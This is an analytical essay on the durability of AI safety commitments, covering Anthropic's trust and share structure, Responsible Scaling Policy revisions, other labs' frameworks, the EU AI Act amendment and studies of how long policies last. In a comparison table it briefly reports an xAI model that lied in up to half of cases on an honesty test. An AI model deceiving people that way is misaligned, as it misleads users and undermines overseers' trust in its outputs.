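Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and are meant to balance the public's interests with those of stockholders.

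In late October 2026 the trust had four trustees and a vacancy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
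- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October

None of the trust's current trustees has made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and they serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The founders helped select the original trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

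The cover of Anthropic's October filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), mentions only that the trust elects a majority of the board. According to Zinner, the final prospectus lets the trust elect four of the seven directors and requires an additional approval for one of those four.

The trust has not always kept these seats filled. One of its directors resigned in May, and it had not replaced him by early October, according to the forum writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The board still had a vacancy in late October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter in force before the share sale, the chief executive could break a tie. The trust can therefore lose its majority by being slow to fill a seat.

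According to the October filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, said the trust could stop company decisions. It can stop at least one kind of decision under the safety policy, but the trustees' main power is to choose directors.

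### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders own a small part of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, owned about 2%. In September the company asked shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

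A company jointly owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds the single Class F share. This share has no economic value, but it carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The ordinary Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%, however many Anthropic issues.

If a majority of the founders agree, they control the share's votes. Four of the seven can therefore outvote every other shareholder, including the other three founders. If no majority forms, the share's votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so a resolution supported by 60% of Class A votes would pass with 60% of the total.

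As founders leave, fewer people are needed to control the group's 50.1% of the vote. The group loses that share only after it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so with three left, two people could control it.

### Who would win a disagreement

| Disagreement | Who prevails |
|---|---|
| Public shareholders against most founders, on a general vote | The founders |
| Founders divided, with no majority | Class A shareholders |
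| Trustees against founders, over three of the trust's four board seats | The trustees |
| Trustees against the board's nominating committee, over the fourth seat | The employees, if the committee calls a vote |
| Trustees against founders and employees together | The founders and employees |
| Trustees and public shareholders against founders, over a merger or most charter changes | Nobody; the founders can block the change |

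The fourth seat matters most, because the trustees can fill three seats alone and the founders can normally fill another three. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, says the trust needs the nominating committee's approval to choose this "designated" director, or to remove one without cause. If the committee refuses, the company's employees decide. Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair, sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

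If the trust filled all four seats with people who agreed with it, those directors could outvote the founders' directors and even replace the chief executive. The founders would keep their own seats. Delaware law normally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve mergers and charter changes, so at Anthropic these decisions need the consent of both the founders and a board that the trust mostly elects.

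The employees could decide the most serious conflicts. They hold Class E shares, which have votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, Anthropic's employees have a formal role. But they work for the founders, and many own stock that would lose value if a dispute damaged the company. Others joined because of its reputation for safety and might side with the trustees.

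Outside investors once had more say in such conflicts. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the trust's outside lawyers, explained that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to grow over time. One way to make such a change under an earlier charter, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, required a majority of the founders' voting stock as well as the support of early investors. The Class F share has made the founders' consent even more important, because investors can no longer win a general vote without it.

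Few outsiders could go to court if somebody broke the trust agreement. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can enforce it. Any other investor or group can sue only if it has held at least 10% of the eligible voting power for a year and keeps it throughout the lawsuit, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares. Even if only half of them counted toward eligible voting power, a 10% holding would be worth about $70 billion at the announced offer price of $83 (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon and Google are among the largest outside owners, but their shares have no general vote.

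### What the Responsible Scaling Policy promised

The trust's documents are hard to change, but Anthropic can change its safety policy much more easily. The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay a release whenever its models advanced beyond what its safety procedures could handle. In the second version, from October 2024, the company promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

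Both versions had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed looser limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. A footnote in the 2024 text said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

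Version 3.0, published in February 2026, moved this concern about rivals from the footnotes into the main policy. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Version 2 (2024–25) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing alone | Required if safeguards fall short, with an exception for reckless rivals | Clearest when Anthropic believes it has a significant lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is low |
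| Stricter safeguards for future models | Anthropic's own commitment | Partly a recommendation for the industry |
| Public reporting | Reports tied to capability thresholds | Regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals |
| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | External review of risk reports in some circumstances |

Under the revised policy, readers can learn more about what Anthropic thinks the risks are, but they have less assurance that the company will pause because of them.

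Anthropic had already weakened a narrower commitment in May 2025. Days before it first applied its third safety level to a released model, it changed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against some sophisticated insiders. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but the timing still shows that a promise is weak when the company that made it can edit it as the deadline approaches.

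### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, told Time that the company would not help anyone by stopping model training while competitors raced ahead. In its new policy, Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security without government help.

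The argument about rivals has some merit. If one of the five developers in the earlier example were certain not to release the dangerous system, the chance that any of them would release it would fall only from 41% to 34%. A pause by Anthropic would do more good if its model were more dangerous than the others, or if the pause persuaded governments or rivals to act.

Critics reply that a promise to pause is most valuable when keeping it would hurt the company. The new policy excuses Anthropic from pausing when a rival is close behind, which is when a pause would hurt it most. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time that he worried about losing clear thresholds, because danger could then build up gradually without any one moment when people became alarmed.

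If every leading company promises to pause only if the others do, none will go first, even if all would prefer a joint pause. Under its old policy, Anthropic had both the authority and the duty to pause on its own. It keeps the authority under the new policy, but the duty now depends largely on other companies. Mowshowitz found the same position in the October filing, where Anthropic offered to accept evaluators inside the company but wanted slower development to apply across the industry.

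Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. It knows more than outsiders about its own models but not about its rivals' unreleased ones, and it has a commercial reason to think the race is close.

### Who approved the change

Under the 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, proposed changes to it, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The board approved version 3.0 this way. It did not need the trustees' agreement, so the trust could advise on this decision but not veto it.

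Trust-elected directors could have objected, but they did not have a majority in February, before the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April. Nobody outside the company could have restored the promise, since SB 53 lets a developer change its own framework. Under the test from the first section, the arrangement failed on the promise to pause, whether or not the board was right to drop it.

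Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide for most models whether a risk assessment and the resulting plan are adequate. Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, so founders can make both decisions. The trust has a direct veto only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already pose similar risks. Both the board and the trust must then approve the report, as Sharma explains.

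This veto applies to the argument that critics distrust most. But it takes effect only if management recognises that it is relying heavily on that argument, and the board could remove the requirement by amending the policy. The trust's right to elect directors is much more secure because it is in the company's charter.

A board committee on safety and risk also helps to oversee models. KSL reported that the committee's members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and that the trust had elected both. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule sending release decisions to Anthropic's board. OpenAI's safety committee, in contrast, has written authority to halt a release.

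### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have no equivalent of the trust. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, so neither has shareholders of its own who could replace its leaders.

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
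|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the votes | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of Meta's votes in 2025 | Elon Musk, through majority voting control of SpaceX |
| Who approves a risky release | Internal councils review safety plans | Senior executives, after internal and outside experts assess the risk | The August 2025 framework assigns "risk owners" but no clear final approver |
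| Who can amend the framework | The company | The company | The company |
| Notice of a material change | Published with reasons within 30 days, under SB 53 | Same | Same |
| Amendment that strengthened it | September 2025: added harmful manipulation and more on misaligned models | 2026: a new framework added loss of control | August 2025: replaced a draft that covered only future systems |
| Main weakness | Presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry | No outside body must consent to a release | Accepted a model that lied in up to half of the cases on one honesty test |

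SB 53 lets a company publish its reasons for changing a policy up to 30 days after the change, so its notice rule does not help much beforehand. The rule still makes quiet amendments riskier. Before the law, outsiders often found changes by comparing old and new copies of a policy.

The amendments at these three companies mostly broadened their frameworks, while Anthropic's weakened its promise to pause. This is partly because Anthropic had promised more. A company that never committed to pause on its own has no such commitment to withdraw, so judging companies by how many promises they weakened would favour those that made vague ones.

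Google had already raised the same concern in its framework, warning that safeguards do much less good when only one developer adopts them. OpenAI added a similar condition in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such conditions give companies a reason to remove a safeguard when a rival does.

### Founder control as protection and as risk

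The best argument for the Class F share is that safety measures can cost money and ordinary shareholders may not want to pay. A chief executive with 2% of the votes could lose their job for delaying a profitable model. With the founders in control, investors who dislike a delay can sell their shares but cannot replace the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors for putting the mission ahead of profit. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, which reduces their financial interest in growth, but they still have a great deal to gain.

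The founders can probably afford a short delay too. Sharma suggests that boards test whether they could pay for a 90-day delay. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales after costs, and that $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the year after September. If those payments were spread evenly, 90 days would cost about $18 billion, before counting revenue from models already on sale. A long pause would be harder to afford, because the company has committed about $900 billion in total, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

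The case against founder control is that it protects whatever the founders decide, including a decision to take more risk. Page and Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk are also well protected from their investors, and their companies' safety policies differ widely. The beliefs of the people in control therefore explain more of the difference than their voting power does. If most of Anthropic's founders came to think caution was a mistake, public shareholders could not stop them, and the trustees could do so only through the board.

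The founders' special share also protects only against pressure from investors. Before the founders had it, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, and it cited competition from other developers rather than demands from investors. That competition will continue, and suppliers can withhold financing if Anthropic doesn't meet the conditions in its contracts. Mowshowitz notes that the company told investors it would lose to competitors unless AI speeds up its own development, so the founders have a strong business reason to keep developing AI.

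Founder control will eventually end. When the Class F share lapses, the non-trust directors will depend on ordinary shareholders. The board will also split into three groups with three-year terms, as KSL reported, which will make a quick takeover difficult. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Today's trustees, or their successors, will have chosen the trustees who serve then.

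## Do laws that need many institutions' consent last longer outside the United States?

Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to drop its promise to pause. Changing the European Union's AI Act requires agreement from three institutions, one of which represents 27 national governments. If joint consent makes safety measures last, the AI Act should be hard to weaken.

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026, before its main duties for high-risk uses of AI took effect. The amendment postponed those duties by a year or more. It left the rules for the most capable models almost unchanged, although France, Germany and Italy had tried in 2023 to keep those rules out of the act.

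### How the EU makes a law

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can normally propose an EU law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, must then both adopt the same text.

The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which takes at least 15 governments representing 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population, so no single government has a veto. The Commission keeps some influence after proposing a law, because for most of the process the Council needs all 27 votes to change the text against the Commission's wishes.

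Negotiators from the three institutions usually settle the text in closed meetings called trilogues before the formal votes. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the 2026 amendment followed this route. In a letter of 13 May, the Council's representative promised to approve the agreed text if the Parliament adopted it. The Parliament adopted it on 16 June, and the Council approved it on 29 June.

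### The objections of 2023

The Commission's April 2021 proposal dealt mainly with uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. By autumn 2023 the negotiators were working towards stricter duties for more powerful models.

On 18 November, less than three weeks before a decisive trilogue, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing rules for these models in the act. They argued that the risks came from how people applied AI, not from the technology itself. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct instead, with penalties only after repeated breaches. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their change of position to pressure from their own AI companies and warned that it could endanger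 the whole act.

The three countries have nearly half of the EU's population, far more than the 35% needed to block a law, but blocking also requires four governments. Any fourth government would have been enough, so the others had to take the threat seriously.

A few days earlier, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, had mentioned a possible solution: negotiators could leave these models out of the act and leave the details to a future AI body and later implementing acts. He did not want this, and it would have moved the decision from three institutions to a much smaller group of officials.

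The Commission instead offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and the institutions reached a deal in December 2023. Ambassadors from all 27 governments approved the text in February 2024. France, Germany and Italy got a code of practice that companies can use to show compliance, but the duties behind it are binding and the Commission can fine companies that break them.

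Under the final act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The three governments probably gave way because the model rules were part of a much larger law. To block the chapter they disliked, they would have had to block the whole law after more than two years of work, with a European election due in June 2024. They also didn't oppose all obligations, since they had called for "mandatory self-regulation" in their own paper.

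### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies were supposed to be able to meet them by following detailed technical standards, but the standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Many governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules.

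The standards bodies had no vote on the AI Act, but their delays helped postpone part of it. A law may be of little use until other organisations finish the work it depends on.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have let the Commission alone control, within limits, when the high-risk duties started. They would have started some months after the Commission decided that the standards and guidance were good enough, or on a fixed final date if it never did.

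On 26 March 2026, the Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a position that replaced this mechanism with fixed dates, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Council and the Commission also accepted fixed dates. Talks on 28 April still ended without a deal after 12 hours, as Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported.

The dispute was about AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and industrial machinery. The Parliament wanted to leave them to those laws, but the Council and the Commission disagreed. Casovan reports in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's own negotiators, warned that the change might be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". More than 40 civil society organisations had raised the same concern.

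Without a deal, the original August deadline would have stood. All three institutions wanted to avoid that, so each had a strong reason to compromise. They agreed on 7 May to exempt machinery from most of the act but keep the other products within it. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

| Subject | Before the amendment | Final text, as published on EUR-Lex |
|---|---|---|
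| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Covered directly | Moved to machinery law, with equivalent requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025 | Duties unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Same date for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on sale |
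| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Staff training in AI | Companies must ensure sufficient knowledge, as far as they can | Companies must support learning, with no guaranteed level |

The need for joint consent limited how far the Commission could loosen the act. It had proposed replacing companies' duty to train their staff with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage training. It also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems used in a high-risk area that the companies had judged not to be high-risk. The final text keeps both duties in a weaker form. The ban on sexual images was added to the Commission's proposal after a scandal over the chatbot Grok.

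The final deal was less popular in the Parliament than its own March position. It passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, compared with 23 in March (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). Some critics thought the amendment did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gained time.

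For some systems, though, the delay works more like an exemption. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design later changes significantly. A company that has sold even one unit by then can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have been covered under the old date but may now be exempt indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

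The amendment took just over eight months from proposal to law, while the original act had taken 39 months. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister whose government chaired the Council, called it proof that Europe can act with "unity, ambition and speed", according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The speed is also a warning against relying on joint consent to make a law last. The three institutions were able to postpone much of the act quickly because by then they all wanted to.

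### Why the rules for the most capable models survived

The amendment left the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models unchanged, but it removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice "general validity" across the EU. According to the final text, these codes have limited legal effect, so formal approval isn't strictly necessary. Meta declined to sign the code for general-purpose models in July 2025. It must still meet the act's duties, but it can show compliance in another way.

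The same institutions amended the act in one negotiation, so the number of veto players can't explain why the model rules did better than the high-risk rules. One likely reason is that the model rules had applied since August 2025, three months before the Commission's proposal, so the largest developers had already had to prepare for them. As in Colorado, a rule is probably easier to remove before anyone has had to follow it.

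The model rules also depended less on unfinished work. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for technical standards on general-purpose models, and it pointed companies to the code of practice instead. The high-risk rules affect many ordinary European businesses, while the strictest model rules affect a handful of developers, most of them American or Chinese. More voters and companies therefore asked European politicians for relief from the high-risk rules.

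It is too early to call the model rules durable. The Commission could not fine developers under them until 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The rules may not be seriously tested until the Commission imposes its first large fine or a European developer complains that they are holding it back.

The EU AI Act's thresholds are easier to update than its duties. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ compute threshold itself, but the Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The threshold is therefore harder to change than the one in Biden's executive order was, but easier than the one in California's SB 53.

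### Enforcement by the AI Office

Making and amending the AI Act takes joint consent, but enforcing its rules on general-purpose models does not. The Commission enforces those rules through its AI Office, and national authorities have no power to do so themselves. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

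The 2026 amendment also made the AI Office responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some areas, including law enforcement, border management and the courts. If a national authority suspects that a company under the office's supervision has broken the rules, it can ask the office to act. The office must answer within four months and can refuse if it gives reasons.

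Central enforcement has clear advantages. Few national authorities could afford specialists who can test a frontier model, and 27 authorities might reach different conclusions. Critics of the EU's data protection law have long complained that its enforcement relied too much on Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. A central office avoids that problem, but if it is too slow or too cautious, no national authority can step in.

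Staffing is another weak point. The Commission estimated that the office's new tasks would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. The Parliament added a requirement for adequate resources (Inside Privacy, *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*). But the final wording is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the office still has to compete for money each year.

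The AI Office is much more secure than the American testing centre, because a statute sets out its tasks and a new commissioner cannot cancel them. Fines also need a formal Commission decision, so no official can impose one alone. Inaction takes less agreement, because a few senior officials can probably decide which companies the office looks at closely. Those officials work for an institution that is also trying to make European industry more competitive. A panel of independent scientists can warn the office about a dangerous model, but it cannot make the office act.

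### The withdrawn liability directive

The Commission's control over proposals gives it a veto point before the Parliament and the Council decide. It used this veto on the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm unless the company proved otherwise.

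In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Neither the full Parliament nor the Council had voted on it. The Parliament can ask the Commission for a new proposal but cannot force it to make one.

In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission must give reasons for withdrawing a proposal and cannot use withdrawal as a general veto over laws it dislikes. But a court could at most revive a withdrawn proposal, and the Parliament and the Council would still have to agree on it.

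Whether the arrangement failed the test from the first section depends on whether the directive would have passed if the Commission had not withdrawn it. It might not have, because the Council had not settled on a position in more than two years. Injured people also still have some remedies. A revised directive on defective products, which governments must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and makes some claims easier. It applies mainly to death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone unfairly rejected by a hiring system.

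The AI Act and the liability directive both needed the consent of the European Parliament and the Council to become law. Once the AI Act was law, the Commission needed their consent even to delay it. The Commission could withdraw the liability directive on its own because the directive was still a proposal.

### Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and China

| Country | Who had to agree | Measure | Result |
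|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Both houses of Parliament, under a minority government | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, proposed in 2022 | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| United Kingdom | In practice, a cabinet with a large majority | Bill on the most powerful models, promised in 2024 | Not introduced by the end of 2025 |
| South Korea | National Assembly and president | AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 | In force since January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year |
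| China | Party leadership and the ministries under it | Rules on public generative AI services, 2023 | In force four months after the first draft |

In June 2022, Canada's government introduced its AI bill as part of a larger privacy bill. The bill was still in a House of Commons committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills. An election followed before Parliament sat again. One person's decision ended the bill, but Trudeau was responding to a crisis in his party, not to the bill's contents. Long procedures give unrelated events more time to stop a measure, and this bill had already spent two and a half years in Parliament.

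The UK's Labour Party won a large majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. A government with such a majority can pass almost any bill it wants, since the House of Lords can usually only delay one. But ministers repeatedly delayed the AI bill and had not introduced it by the end of 2025, so the UK AI Security Institute continued testing models without a statute. Having few veto points makes it easier for a government to act but doesn't give it a reason to. When a promise depends only on the cabinet's support, ministers can also abandon it without a vote that anyone has to defend.

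South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI law almost unanimously, less than two weeks after it had impeached the president, so joint consent was possible even in a political crisis. The law requires safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and took effect on 22 January 2026. But the science ministry decided not to impose fines for at least the first year. It could do this without changing the statute, whereas the EU needed a new law to postpone its high-risk duties. The practical loss in South Korea is small, because the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

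In China, no opposition party, independent court or state government can block a rule the leadership wants. The internet regulator published draft rules on public generative AI services in April 2023, and a softer version took effect that August. For example, the draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, while the final rules ask companies to take effective steps to make it more accurate. Ministries do bargain with one another, and seven agencies issued the final rules together.

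China can also drop plans quickly. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 mentioned a general AI law, but the 2025 plan left it out. The rules on generative AI have lasted so far, probably because the leaders who approved them are still in power, which fits the earlier arithmetic on turnover. Their survival is weak evidence of whether they would last under new leaders.

### What so few cases can show

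The Digital Omnibus shows that joint consent does not always protect a law, and the UK's missing bill shows that a government with few veto players does not always act. But these few cases cannot show how much joint consent protects laws on average, because the countries differ in too many other ways, including how many frontier developers they have and how much they depend on American technology.

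The period is also too short to judge how durable these laws are. The EU elected a new Parliament in 2024, but Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it proposed delaying parts of the Act. South Korea's law has been in force for less than a year.

Comparisons within one system are more informative because the institutions stay the same. In the EU, a law already in force outlasted a proposal, and duties that companies already had to follow outlasted those that had not begun. Both differences suggest that a measure's survival depends more on how far it has progressed by the time its opponents organise than on the number of veto players, which explains neither difference.

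The new start date of 2 December 2027 will be another test. The standards bodies had published only one of the delayed standards by October 2026. If most of the others are still missing in late 2027, companies will probably ask for a second postponement, and any one of the three institutions could refuse it.

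## Which laws and agencies have lasted in fields other than AI?

AI laws are too new for anyone to calculate how long they usually last. In other fields, political scientists have followed thousands of American executive orders, agencies and programmes over several decades. Their studies suggest that a measure's legal form affects its survival, but that laws that opponents had to agree on do not necessarily last longer.

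### Executive orders

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which estimates the risk that a measure will end in a given period and can include measures still in force. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, extended her data to nearly 6,500 orders issued up to January 2021. Presidents never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders. An order had about an 11% chance of ending in the next presidential term, and that chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party.

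Biden's AI order was unusual in lasting less than 15 months. But most orders are routine, which Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* suggests may be why reversal rates were similar whether the presidency had changed parties (7.8% a year) or not (7.1%). Controversial orders can be much less stable. After Ronald Reagan first barred foreign aid to organisations that provide abortions, every change of party in the White House up to 2021 brought a reversal of the policy.

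Presidents also change orders without revoking them. *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31% and amended 21%, with some overlap.

An order is harder to undo once it has had physical effects. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents revoked 21% of orders that moved, released or assigned government property or staff, compared with 30% of other orders. In 2015 Barack Obama recalled some military equipment, including grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles, from local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the police did not get the equipment back, because the government had already destroyed much of it. The testing guidance that agencies published under Biden's AI order also outlasted it.

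An order can also gain defenders. *Persistent unilateral action* presents a formal model in which a president acts on behalf of a weak interest group, and the policy then strengthens the group enough to soften later opposition.

These results depend partly on how researchers treat the data. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23% of all revocations in Thrower's data, and most of them had already outlived their purpose. Lowande and Poznansky found that the results of survival models changed with the specification, so they mainly tested whether an order survived the next presidential term.

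### Agencies

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) follows 423 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 59% of which had ended by 1997. Its survival analysis suggests that agencies created by statute were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to last 50 years than those created by executive action. Agencies whose leaders served fixed terms had about a 35% chance of lasting that long, compared with 25% for others. A rule limiting how many leaders could come from one party more than doubled the chance of lasting 50 years.

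Having several leaders did not by itself help agencies last. Lewis's coefficients imply that a commission without fixed terms or party balance lasts about half as long as a comparable agency with a single head, while a commission with both protections lasts about two and a half times as long. These estimates are rough because only 59 agencies in the data had fixed terms and only 23 had party balance.

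Lewis explains the pattern by arguing that agencies with more protection from the president stay closer to what Congress wants. He had to assume that these agencies do so, because he had no direct measure of their policies.

An agency's work can continue after the agency is abolished. Lewis counted four narcotics agencies as terminated when the government replaced them with the stronger Drug Enforcement Administration. In an earlier article, Lewis noted that when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining functions. An agency can also survive while its work changes, as the federal AI testing centre has done under three names.

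Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, studied only the 63 organisations created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, to reduce differences in the agencies' origins. All began under a Democratic president and Congress during an economic crisis, and 16 still existed in 2007. Those led by a board or commission were at greater risk of termination than the others for about six and a half years, and at lower risk after that. Neither creation by statute nor a clause setting an end date had a significant effect.

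The two studies also differ on who ends agencies. In Lewis's data, an agency's risk of ending was 65% higher when the president came from a different party than the one in power when the agency was created. But Democratic presidents and Congresses abolished 83% of the New Deal organisations that ended. Even an agency's creators may lose interest in it or decide that it has done its job.

### Laws and federal programmes

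Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal programmes rather than the agencies that run them. Their data covered all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. A summary from the Niskanen Center puts a programme's chance of changing or ending at 4–5% in each of its first ten years, and its chance of ending outright at about 1%. About 15% ended within 20 years. A programme that survived its first decade was much more likely to continue unchanged.

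If 4.5% of programmes are altered each year, about 63% would reach the end of their first decade unaltered. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are both still in that riskier early period. The comparison with AI laws is loose because these were mainly spending programmes, whose recipients have a direct reason to defend them. A safety law imposes costs on a few companies and spreads its benefits across people who may not notice them.

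In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied which significant laws Congress later amended and found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. A law that had to satisfy opposing parties may contain compromises that each side later wants to revise. A unified majority can write a clearer law and protect it better.

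Executive orders show the opposite pattern. Lowande and Poznansky found that orders issued when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency were about three percentage points more likely to end in the next term. Thrower attributes this pattern to presidents issuing more moderate orders when they face a hostile Congress, which gives their successors less reason to revoke them.

| Study | What it followed | Main result | Main limit |
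|---|---|---|---|
| Lowande and Poznansky | Nearly 6,500 executive orders, 1937–2021 | Presidents never revoked 74% | Most orders are routine |
| Lewis | 423 agencies, 1946–97 | 59% ended | Counts mergers as endings |
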